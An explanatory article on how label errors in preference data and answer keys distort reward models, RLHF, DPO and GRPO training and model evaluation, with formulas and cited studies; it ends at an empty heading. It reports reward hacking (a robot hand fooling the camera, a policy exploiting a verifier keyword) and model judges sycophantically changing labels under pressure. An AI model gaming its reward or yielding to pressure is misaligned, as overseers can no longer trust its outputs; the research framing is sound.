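# How systematic label errors affect reward models, AI alignment training and evaluation

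## How labels become a training signal and a test score

A large language model first learns to write by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of text, much of it from the web. It can then continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore give it further training, called post-training, to steer it towards the responses they want, and they test the result. Both post-training and testing depend on labels. A label is a judgement recorded by a rater, who may be a person or another model. Examples include a note that one response is better than another and the stored answer to a test question.

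Some of the mistakes raters make are random, but others follow a pattern, such as favouring the longer of two answers. A model can learn such a pattern and repeat the error, and a test whose labels contain the same error will count the model's behaviour as correct.

One example can show how a label becomes a training signal and a test score. A train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:20, and the question is how long the journey takes. Response A correctly gives two and a half hours, in one line. Response B sets out its working in tidy steps but makes a subtraction error and gives three and a half hours.

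### Written answers

The simplest way to use labels is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, which gave the company a training set of some 13,000 prompts. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but developers exclude the prompt's tokens from the loss so that the model learns to write answers rather than prompts (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

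The written answer is itself the label. If a contractor submits response B, training raises the probability of every token in it, including the wrong total, because nothing in the procedure checks the subtraction. Lambert reports that answers from stronger models have largely replaced human ones at this stage, except on some of the hardest problems. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million examples, most of them synthetic. A model trained on another model's answers can learn the errors in them.

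### From a choice to a reward

Telling a good answer from a bad one is usually easier than writing a good one, so developers also collect comparisons. A rater sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The responses and the rater's choice form a preference pair. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Misjudging one response in a ranking of nine can therefore mislabel up to eight pairs.

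Raters cannot score every response that a model will produce in training, so developers fit a reward model to stand in for them. This is usually a language model with an altered final layer, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

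Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 0.8 gives 69%. Only the difference counts: adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

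−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model already scores A 0.8 above B. If a rater checks the arithmetic and picks A, the loss is 0.37 and training widens the gap a little. If the rater skims and picks B because they like its tidy working, the loss is 1.17 and training narrows the gap. The loss formula includes the rater's choice but not the actual length of the journey.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that each response has one underlying score, which raters' choices reflect with some noise. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that real preferences may run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can represent.

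It is hard to tell from the raters alone how much error their choices contain. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on some raters' choices predicted the others' with 69.6% accuracy. But agreement measures only consistency, and two raters who are both misled by tidy working will agree and both be wrong about the train. Lambert notes that the chosen response need not be correct, only better than its rival, and both may be false. In his example of two poems about a goldfish, no fact settles which is better. Calling a preference label wrong therefore requires a standard outside the label, such as the facts or the instructions the rater was supposed to follow.

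### Training the policy

The language model being trained is called the policy, and it can be treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels at this stage. The reward model's scores replace the raters' judgments, so any error it has learned also affects how it scores responses that no rater saw.

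Developers do not let the policy chase the score without restraint. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_ref the reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another: it averages, over the responses the policy now gives, the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

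The number β sets the optimisation pressure, that is, how strongly training pushes the policy towards high scores. The objective has an exact solution, which algorithms such as PPO approximate:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). If A's reward is 0.8 higher than B's, the odds increase by a factor of 2.2 when β = 1 and nearly 3,000 when β = 0.1. If careless labels give B the higher reward by the same margin, the odds shift towards B by the same factors.

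Training uses a proxy reward, which can differ from the true reward, the score that error-free labels would have given. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) attributes the gap to reward models learning what humans approve of, which is not the same as what is good. In one example it describes, raters used flat images of a three-dimensional scene to judge whether a robotic hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of towards the object, and it earned a high proxy reward without grasping anything. If training optimises such a proxy hard enough, the true reward can start to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

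Developers can also use a reward model to steer the output without changing the policy. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. A larger N applies more optimisation pressure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that this amounts to reweighting the original distribution. If U is the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than a given response, and ties are rare, best-of-N multiplies that response's probability by N · U^(N−1). With N = 16, a response at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, and one with a median score becomes about 2,000 times less likely. If the reward model wrongly gives a response the highest score of the N, the user receives that response. Developers often then fine-tune the policy on the winning responses, which is called rejection sampling, so the responses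 that won by mistake become training examples.

### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is a normalising constant that nobody can cheaply compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy, the reference and the pair:

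−log σ(β · log(π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − β · log(π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)))

where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. Each training step raises the probability of y_c relative to y_r. The step is larger when the policy's implied scores rank the pair the wrong way round, as judged by the label. This is sensible if the label is right. If the rater picked B and the policy already leans towards A, the mistaken pair gets a bigger step than a correct label on the same pair would have. DPO also removes an opportunity for inspection, since there is no stand-alone reward model that a developer could test for a taste for tidy working before the policy learns from it.

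### Verifiers and groups

For questions with checkable answers, developers can replace the reward model with a verifier, a program or model that marks each response right or wrong. The simplest verifier for mathematics extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with a stored reference answer, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier runs the response against a set of tests. Much of the skill of most reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, comes from this kind of training.

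A popular algorithm for it is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, the verifier marks them all, and the algorithm compares each mark with the rest of its group:

advantage of response i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

GRPO makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Like PPO, it limits how much a change in probability can improve the training objective in any one update, and its standard version includes a KL penalty.

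Suppose seven of eight responses to the train question give the correct answer, two and a half hours, and one says three and a half. With the right reference answer, each of the seven gets an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong response gets −2.65. If the reference answer is mistakenly recorded as three and a half hours, the wrong response gets +2.65 and the seven correct ones get −0.38 each. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantage largest for a response that stands alone in its group. This helps when only one of the eight responses solves a hard problem, but it also strongly reinforces a lone wrong response that matches an incorrect reference answer. Some variants of GRPO omit the division.

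If no response matches the faulty answer, all eight marks are 0, all advantages are 0, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Many developers remove such prompts beforehand. Lambert describes a common filter that keeps only problems the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. This filter also removes many faulty reference answers, but it keeps those that match a mistake the model often makes, which are the ones that do harm.

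A verifier can also mark a response incorrectly when the reference answer is right. It may reject "150 minutes" because it expects "2.5 hours", which is a false negative, or accept a wrong response, which is a false positive. Shapira and colleagues treat a bias in a verifier's reward as a specification failure, because a properly written verifier would not have it, and a bias in a learned reward as a statistical pattern inherited from the raters. This distinction helps in deciding where to look for the fault. In either case, training optimizes the policy for the reward, possibly with less constraint under a verifier, since many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty.

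### The test score

Evaluation also uses labels. In the simplest case, a test compares a model's answers with a set of reference answers, called the answer key, and reports accuracy, the share that match. If the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, while a model whose only mistakes are the same 50 scores 100%.

When there is no answer key, a judge compares or grades the responses. The main measure for InstructGPT was how often raters preferred its output. They preferred the largest version to GPT-3, the model it was trained from, in 85% of comparisons, plus or minus 3 points. That margin covers only sampling error. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a model judge that favours long responses, with no unbiased human labels to check it against. Judging more examples narrows the margin of error without reducing this kind of bias.

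The contractors who supplied OpenAI's training comparisons for InstructGPT also carried out its main evaluations, so the model could have scored well by suiting those particular people's quirks. To check for this, OpenAI hired a second set of raters who had labelled none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first group. This is decent evidence that the model's scores didn't merely reflect the first group's quirks, but it provides little evidence about biases that both groups share, such as a liking for confident prose.

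### Labels as instructions

Alignment here means getting a model to act as its developers or users intend. Developers put that intention into the model's parameters mainly through labels. Casper and colleagues count it as a strength of RLHF that people can convey a goal by judging examples, without having to write it down as a formula. But training uses only the judgements. If two different intentions would lead raters to choose the same responses, both intentions produce the same training data, and if raters choose something the developers did not intend, training treats that choice as intended.

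Written rules do not easily avoid label errors. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, people write a list of principles, but a language model revises answers to fit them and uses them to pick the better of two responses. The resulting answers and preference pairs therefore include the model's mistakes in interpreting the principles. OpenAI publishes a document on how its models should behave, but Lambert notes that outsiders do not know exactly how it translates into data collection.

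Even careful raters may be following instructions that differ from the developers' aim. OpenAI asked its InstructGPT raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about" (Ouyang et al.). On a harmful request, a rater who followed the training instructions perfectly could therefore have preferred a response that would be marked as worse under the evaluation instructions.

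## Random errors, systematic errors and where they come from

A rater who correctly follows a mistaken instruction has not made an error, but the resulting label can do as much harm as a rater's error. Counting wrong labels therefore requires defining what makes a label wrong. The distribution of errors also matters, because collecting more labels removes some kinds of error and can concentrate others.

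### Four kinds of error

Assume for now that every item, whether a pair of responses or a single response to be graded, has a true label. The item's error rate is the chance that a rater gives it a different label.

Label errors are random if the error rate is the same for all items with the same true label. A rater who clicks the wrong button on one pair in twenty makes random errors, since the slip is as likely on a question about trains as on one about poetry.

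Error is class-dependent if its rate depends only on the true label. A verifier might reject 10% of correct responses and accept 2% of wrong ones, whatever those responses contain. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), a study of faulty verifiers, counts this as random error too, because its definition requires only that the error be independent of the question and the response once the true label is known. The false positive and false negative rates then stay constant throughout training, however the policy's responses change.

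Error is item-dependent if its rate varies among items with the same true label. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write the rate as ρ(x), where x is the item. They argue that preference data typically contain this kind of error because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, and they point out that most methods for learning from noisy labels assume class-dependent error instead. Item-dependent error need not favour a particular sort of response. For example, if raters guess whenever a prompt is too technical for them, the labels on technical prompts are less informative but not skewed in any direction.

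Systematic error is item-dependent error that follows a recurring property of the prompts or responses, such as length, tone or format, so a model can learn the pattern and repeat it. For example, Egashira and colleagues describe a verifier that accepts any wrong answer containing a certain keyword. Its false-positive rate can rise during training because the policy can learn to use the keyword.

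An overall error rate does not show whether errors are random or systematic. Suppose the worse response is longer in 20% of pairs, and raters choose it in 60% of those pairs but err on only 10% of the rest. Their overall error rate is 20%, the same as that of raters who err at random on one pair in five. But the raters who err at random still pick the better response 80% of the time on every kind of pair, while the others usually pick the worse response when it is longer.

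### Disagreement and the wrong question

Some items have no true label. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) studied HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful or more harmless of two responses. When a user asks for travel recommendations and one response suggests shopping while the other suggests the zoo, the better answer depends on the user's tastes, which the rater does not know. Two careful raters can choose differently without either being wrong.

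Labellers can also disagree about values. In the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 rates each response on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. A widely used version reduces these ratings to one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. *Helpful or Safe?* argues that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, this reduction forces a choice between them. Someone with different priorities could reasonably have labelled the same pair the other way.

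A badly chosen question is a different problem, because raters may all answer it correctly, and better raters would produce the same labels. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a model built to detect alignment failures, describes one such case. SycophancyEval is a benchmark for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but in one part of it the label records whether the answer was correct. A small model, Qwen3.5-2B, got 44 out of 50 of these questions wrong even when the user had offered no opinion, so most of the answers counted as sycophantic were plain mistakes. OpenAI's instruction to its InstructGPT raters to put helpfulness first had a similar flaw.

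### Some hard cases

Whether label errors are random or systematic depends on how the labels relate to the responses, not on what caused the errors. A tired rater who always picks the longer response makes systematic errors, because the rater is wrong whenever the longer response is worse. On the train question from the previous section, this rater picks response B, which has tidy working but the wrong total. If the longer response is better in 70% of pairs, the rater is right 70% of the time. That accuracy may look respectable, since OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about as often. Another tired rater, who stops reading and clicks at random, is wrong on half of all pairs, but those clicks contain no false preference for a model to learn.

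A rater's bias towards the left-hand response can cause random or systematic errors, depending on how the software places the responses. For example, a rater might err on 10% of pairs when the better response is on the left and on 30% when it is on the right. If the software shuffles the responses and the training data omit their positions, the errors are unrelated to anything in the text, and the rater has a random error rate of 20%. If the software always puts the newer model's response on the left, the same bias causes a systematic error in that model's favour.

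Labels can also be biased when none of them is individually wrong. If two responses are equally bad, choosing either one is not an error. But if raters settle such pairs by picking the longer response, a model trained on their labels can learn to prefer length.

### What voting removes

A common remedy for unreliable raters is to ask several and take the majority. Suppose five raters each mislabel 20% of pairs, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are:

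10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

If five annotators each mislabel 20% of pairs independently, a majority vote cuts the error rate to about 5.8%. But if the same 20% of pairs mislead all five, the vote on those pairs is unanimous and wrong, and the error rate stays at 20%. Because the annotators agree on every pair, measuring their agreement would not reveal these errors.

Many real cases probably lie in between. The raters in the earlier example are wrong 60% of the time when the worse response is longer and 10% of the time otherwise. If five of them judge each pair independently and the majority decides, the error rate falls from 10% to under 1% on pairs where the worse response isn't longer. On pairs where it is, the error rate rises from 60% to 68%, because a majority is more likely than a single rater to pick the answer most raters favour. The overall error rate falls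 from 20% to about 14%, but about 95% of the remaining errors favour the longer response, up from 60% before the vote.

### Mistakes by people

To find the sources of unreliable labels, Yeh and colleagues first sorted the HH-RLHF response pairs by how many of eight high-ranking reward models agreed with the human label. They then drew 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement and had three annotators judge them again. The annotators explained their answers and could choose "both are good" or "both are bad", options the original raters did not have.

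Yeh and colleagues examined pairs where no reward model agreed with the original label and the majority of new annotators also disagreed with it. They attributed 64% of these cases to plain mislabelling. In one pair where no reward model agreed with the label, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests asking the dog, and the rejected one suggests a bed or some toys.

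Mislabelling accounted for only 2% of the pairs on which the three annotators disagreed among themselves. The rest came mostly from different thresholds for what counts as good enough (37%), different criteria (29%) and questions of taste (28%). In pairs that the annotators called "both are bad", the main causes were harmful suggestions in both responses (39%) and false or irrelevant content in both (36%). Yeh and colleagues argue that raters without a "both are bad" option have to choose arbitrarily or rely on trivial details. Relying on trivial details is more worrying, because those details can recur. The samples are small, and the categories describe why a label is unreliable but not whether the errors point in one direction.

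People's preferences may also be less firm than a stored label implies. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) showed 20 HH-RLHF pairs to each of 50 participants recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. After half of the choices, the site displayed the selected response and asked for a justification, but on four trials per person it displayed the other response, labeled as the participant's choice. Participants objected on only 18 of these 200 trials, so they accepted 91% of the swaps without comment. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and an earlier experiment with photographs of faces found a similar rate, 87%. One of Wu's participants chose an explanation of the name "morning star" that referred to Venus, then praised the other response, which calls Lucifer a planet, for being specific and accurate.

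The written justifications make the result less stark. Only 42 of the 200 (21%) drew on the swapped response. Another 69 (34.5%) matched the response the person had actually chosen, which suggests some memory of it, and 71 (35.5%) were too vague to trace to either. The experiment is good evidence that people seldom notice a substitution when only one response is on the screen. It does not measure how many labels are wrong, because the swap came after participants had chosen and ordinary labelling platforms do not swap responses. The participants' agreement with the existing HH-RLHF labels comes closer to measuring that. It was only 56.1%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

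### Mistakes by model judges

Developers increasingly use models as raters. Wu tested fifteen models from eight developers on 200 pairs of responses. Each model chose one response from each pair and explained why. In a follow-up message, Wu calmly thanked the model for preferring the response it had rejected and asked what made that response stronger. Nine models went along with this false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33%.

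Open pressure had a much larger effect. When the follow-up described the choice correctly but added that the other response was much better and the model should reconsider, models gave way at a median rate of 91.4%. That figure covers thirteen models and excludes two for which a coding error mixed the two conditions. Giving way here is a systematic error in the strict sense, since the label follows an opinion stated in the prompt.

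Wu also repeated the calm version with the models' reasons removed, leaving only their choice in the conversation. Four of the fifteen models then accepted the false statement significantly more often, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every misstatement. Wu concludes that some models detect a swap only by checking it against their own earlier text. The finding applies to models from 2024 and 2025, and a judge that labels pairs in bulk may never receive a follow-up message. The practical risk is probably the narrower one that a judge's prompt contains someone's view of the right answer. Polling several judges offers limited protection if they all respond to that view in the same way.

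### Shared working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a source of error that would affect many raters at once. Their idea is that sustained stress or exposure to distressing material changes what a rater prefers. If p₀ is the chance that an unaffected rater prefers a given response, δ the shift under strain, and f the share of labels that strained raters produce, the dataset as a whole will show a preference of

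p₀ + f · δ

With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not move this figure back towards 50%, even if every rater works independently, because the shift is part of the average.

Correlation between raters makes any estimate of the average shift less precise, without changing the shift itself. If raters work in clusters of 200 with an intraclass correlation (how much members of a cluster resemble one another) of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 provides only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

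All of these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite documented psychological strain among content moderators and safety labellers, who have faced violent material, high quotas, insecure contracts and little support. They have much less direct evidence about people who compare chatbot responses. The same workers might rotate between the two kinds of task, or preference prompts about self-harm and abuse might cause strain directly, but public sources do not show whether either happens. Nobody has directly measured the correlation between RLHF raters, and the paper reports no observed shift in their preferences.

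The hypothesis can be tested. If it is right, strained raters should increasingly favour responses that validate the user's feelings at once and put off advice, and the effect on models should appear on prompts about distress or loneliness but hardly at all on neutral ones. Testing whether preferences shift with a rater's exposure would need records that companies keep private. Labels that stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, would count against the hypothesis. This cause of label error is reasonable to suspect but not yet established.

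### Errors introduced after the judgement

A stored label can be wrong even when the rater was right. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a dataset with detailed ratings for each criterion and a separate overall score attached to a written critique. The developers of Zephyr, an open chat model, built their preference pairs from the overall score. While preparing a rival model called Notus, Argilla, a data-annotation company, sorted the pairs by the score of the chosen response and found responses with the top score of 10 whose critiques were highly negative.

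In *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, posted on GitHub, the Argilla developer dvsrepo (2023) described how the bug turned the lowest scores, 1 or less, into high ones such as 10, 8 or 7.5. Argilla narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples, or roughly 3% of the dataset's approximately 64,000 prompts. The error was plainly systematic, because it gave some of the best marks to exactly those responses that the critiques had correctly identified as terrible.

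The bug's effect has since been described as larger than the first-hand account supports. Wu writes that correcting the bug changed the preferred response in almost half of the dataset. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the preferred response changed in about 50% of cases because Argilla switched scoring methods. It had not yet repaired the overall scores, so it used the average of the four detailed ratings instead. The bug can explain only a small part of that change, and much of the rest presumably comes from close calls on which the two methods differ.

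The benchmark results fit this reading. Notus and Zephyr differed only in their preference data, and they scored about the same on two tests of chat ability. Notus scored 91.4% on AlpacaEval and 7.30 on MT-Bench, while Zephyr scored 90.6% and 7.34. The gap would probably be wider if half of Zephyr's labels had been plainly wrong, though both tests may not be sensitive enough to show it.

Automatic labelling rules can similarly produce errors in bulk. *Just Ask Jev* audits 311 disputed benchmark items and attributes 89 to a faulty rule, parser or label definition. 83 of those came from a single benchmark. Only one reader classified each item, so the exact split is uncertain, but such clustering is expected when a program repeatedly applies the same faulty rule.

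### How many labels are wrong?

Pan and colleagues estimated the label error rates of five public datasets with Cleanlab, a software library that flags labels that look doubtful when compared with a trained classifier's predictions. It flagged 39.0% of samples in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, another human preference dataset, but only 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with human and model labels. If these estimates are right, HH-RLHF has about 28 times the error rate of PKU-SafeRLHF.

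That comparison is weak because the labels measure different things. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs that Wu reports, so the flags appear to apply to single responses and not to pairs. A good response is still labelled "rejected" if the other response in its pair was better. A classifier that sees only one of the two cannot detect this, so it would flag many labels as wrong even if every rater had been perfect. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Pan and colleagues used a label for the severity of harm in a response, which a classifier can judge from the response itself.

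Figures for HH-RLHF vary by method. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), which proposes a way to find suspect labels, used language models to check the labels in the test set.

| Evidence against HH-RLHF labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Wu: participants' choices that differed from the stored label | 43.9% |
| Pan and colleagues: samples that Cleanlab flagged | 39.0% |
| Yeh and colleagues: pairs where at most three of eight reward models agreed with the label | 25.8% |
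| *First-Order In-Context Shapley*: randomly drawn test items that one model judge found at fault | 18.4% |
| Yeh and colleagues: pairs where no reward model agreed with the label | 7.1% |

Each of these figures counts disagreement or the checker's own mistakes as well as label errors, so none is an error rate. Wu reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's raters about 63% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the raters would be wrong on 37% of pairs. If both groups made independent errors at the same rate, each would be wrong on about 25%. Wu infers a baseline error of 10% to 15%. But even if each group made independent errors on 15% of pairs, they would agree on about 75%, so pairs without a clear right answer would have to account for the remaining disagreement.

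HH-RLHF contains such pairs. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to judge each pair in the dataset four times and classed a pair as vague if the verdicts split two to two. They also found pairs with two identical responses and pairs with one empty response.

The number of suspect labels depends heavily on the rule used to flag them. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a comparison of cleaning methods, describes one rule that flags a label if a model judge scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one, and another that uses a vote of six reward models. A further method trains reward models on the dataset itself and treats the p% of pairs with the smallest gap in reward as mislabelled. The user chooses p, so this method cannot estimate how many labels are wrong. It also flags close calls, where honest disagreement is most likely.

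Rechecking flagged items shows how reliable the flags are. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* reports that a model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found errors in 31.5% of flagged items in the HH-RLHF test set, compared with 18.4% of random ones. The flags were therefore informative, but the judge did not confirm most of them. It confirmed 191 errors in total. Requiring agreement from at least two of three judges reduced the count to 118, and requiring all three reduced it to 38. Flags can be more accurate than this. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that 81% of the items it flagged in seven benchmarks were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items, although these figures combine wrong labels with items that have no right label.

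Flags also miss some errors, and they are most likely to miss systematic ones. If most raters favour long answers, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to favour them too, and may flag the few labels that correctly prefer a short answer. Outside reward models are an improvement only if their own training data lack the bias. Yeh and colleagues note that these models typically learn from datasets such as UltraFeedback.

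## How a reward model absorbs label errors

The harm that label errors do to a reward model depends mainly on whether the errors correlate with features of the responses. We can derive the effect in both cases from the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Labels that flip at random

Suppose careful raters would choose response A over response B with probability p, and each recorded label then has a chance e of flipping. A label can favour A because the rater chose A and the label survived, or because the rater chose B and the label flipped. The observed preference for A is therefore

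(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, A wins 74% of the labels instead of 90%. Subtracting one half from each side gives

observed preference − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

As long as e is below 50%, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so the response that was ahead stays ahead, but by a smaller amount.

The reward model fits the difference between two responses' scores to the log-odds of the observed preference, log(p / (1 − p)). In this example, the log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05. Larger score differences shrink by a larger factor, because no response can win more than 80% of labels when a fifth of them flip. If careful raters would prefer the same response 99 times in 100, the log-odds are 4.60, and the same flips cut them to 1.35.

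Because the gaps shrink unevenly, the flipped labels no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose that before any labels are flipped, A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. After flipping, the log-odds gap between A and C is 1.34 when raters compare them directly, but 2.09 when the A-B and B-C gaps are added together. The reward model therefore can't match all three gaps exactly, although all three comparisons still favor the correct response.

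More data makes up for much of the effect of randomly flipped labels. If a fraction e of the labels are flipped, the preferred response's expected lead in the labels is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so detecting it takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. That is 2.8 times as many when 20% are flipped, and 25 times as many when 40% are.

### Raters who favour a feature

Now suppose that raters add a bonus b to the log-odds of any response with a certain feature, such as tidy working. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, model this kind of bias as

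P(A beats B) = σ((r_A + b·d_A) − (r_B + b·d_B))

where r is the true reward and d is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it does not. This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula with r + b·d in place of r. A reward model that can represent the feature, trained on enough varied pairs, will therefore learn r + b·d.

In the earlier train question, response B has tidy working but the wrong total. If A's true reward is 0.8 higher, careful raters choose A 69% of the time. If raters give tidy working a bonus of 1.5, the difference becomes 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7, and they choose A only 33% of the time. The reward model then learns to score B 0.7 higher. Extra labels make this wrong ranking more certain, because A's share would typically land within about 5 points of 33% with 100 labels on such pairs, and within half a point with 10,000.

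Testing the reward model on new labels from the same raters would not expose the problem. On pairs like this one, the biased model would match 67% of the labels, while a model that used the true reward would match 33%. The bonus reverses a ranking only if the worse response has the feature, the better one lacks it, and their true rewards differ by less than b, so a badly biased model can still rank most pairs correctly.

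Ferrara and colleagues prove that a bonus shared by all raters cannot be detected from their labels alone. Raising every rater's bonus and lowering the reward for the feature by the same amount leaves the probability of every label unchanged. The labels therefore fit equally well whether tidy working is worth 1.5 or is worth nothing and every rater overrates it. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the labels.

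The votes can show how raters differ if enough of them have judged the same pairs. These differences also do less damage than errors that raters share. If half the raters gave tidy working a bonus of 1.5 and the other half gave it a penalty of 1.5, A would win 33% of the first group's votes and 91% of the second's, or 62% overall. The order would still be right but the margin would be smaller, much as with random flips. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk likewise treat strain as noise if its effects are independent and centred on a stable preference.

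Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that a bias that depends only on the prompt has no effect, because only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt matter. Generosity to every answer about poetry, for example, does no harm. They also note that if two features always occur together, no preference dataset can separate their effects. If every tidy answer in the training data were also correct, the reward model might learn to reward tidiness even if the raters were entirely accurate.

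### What happens when researchers flip labels

Experiments broadly confirm the first derivation. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models on them, starting from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. As the flip rate rose, their predicted probabilities moved closer to 50% but did not reverse, as the formula predicts.

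Those percentages overstate how well the models held up, because random guessing already scores 50%. A model with a peak accuracy of 70% that kept 78.9% of it would be right on only 55% of pairs. The lowest of those percentages came from Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF.

Wu measured the loss of margin directly. In an experiment separate from the work on choice blindness, Wu swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF's training set. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model, one based on DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and one on Gemma, with 2 billion. The average margin between chosen and rejected test responses halved at an estimated 16.3% corruption for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs it ranked as the labels did, fell much more slowly:

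| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (points) | Rankings that differed from the clean model's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

A developer who tracked only accuracy would probably miss the change in the first row, even though the model had changed its ranking of one pair in nine. Some of those changes would presumably also occur between two training runs on clean labels. The model also became less confident overall. Its share of confident, correct predictions fell from 39% on clean labels to almost zero at 50% corruption, and confident mistakes did not become more common.

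The flip formula implies that margins should halve by 25% corruption at the latest, but Gemma's margins took more corruption than that to halve. The formula describes a model that has fully fitted its labels, and after a single pass through the data, even the Gemma model trained on clean labels may not have reached its full margins. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption, but the earlier results do not support a simple rule of that kind. Llama2-7B kept less of its accuracy than a 1-billion-parameter model on all four datasets that Shen and colleagues tested.

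Wu's swaps also added to whatever errors HH-RLHF already contained. If 15% of its labels were wrong at random, swapping 30% would bring the total to 36% rather than 45%, because some swaps would correct an error.

One of Wu's results suggests that random label errors can also have a systematic effect. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels swapped. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, the rank correlation was 0.39. Random labels cannot create a preference for length, so it must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the pretrained model. Random errors can apparently strengthen this bias by weakening the signal that competes with it.

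### Close calls

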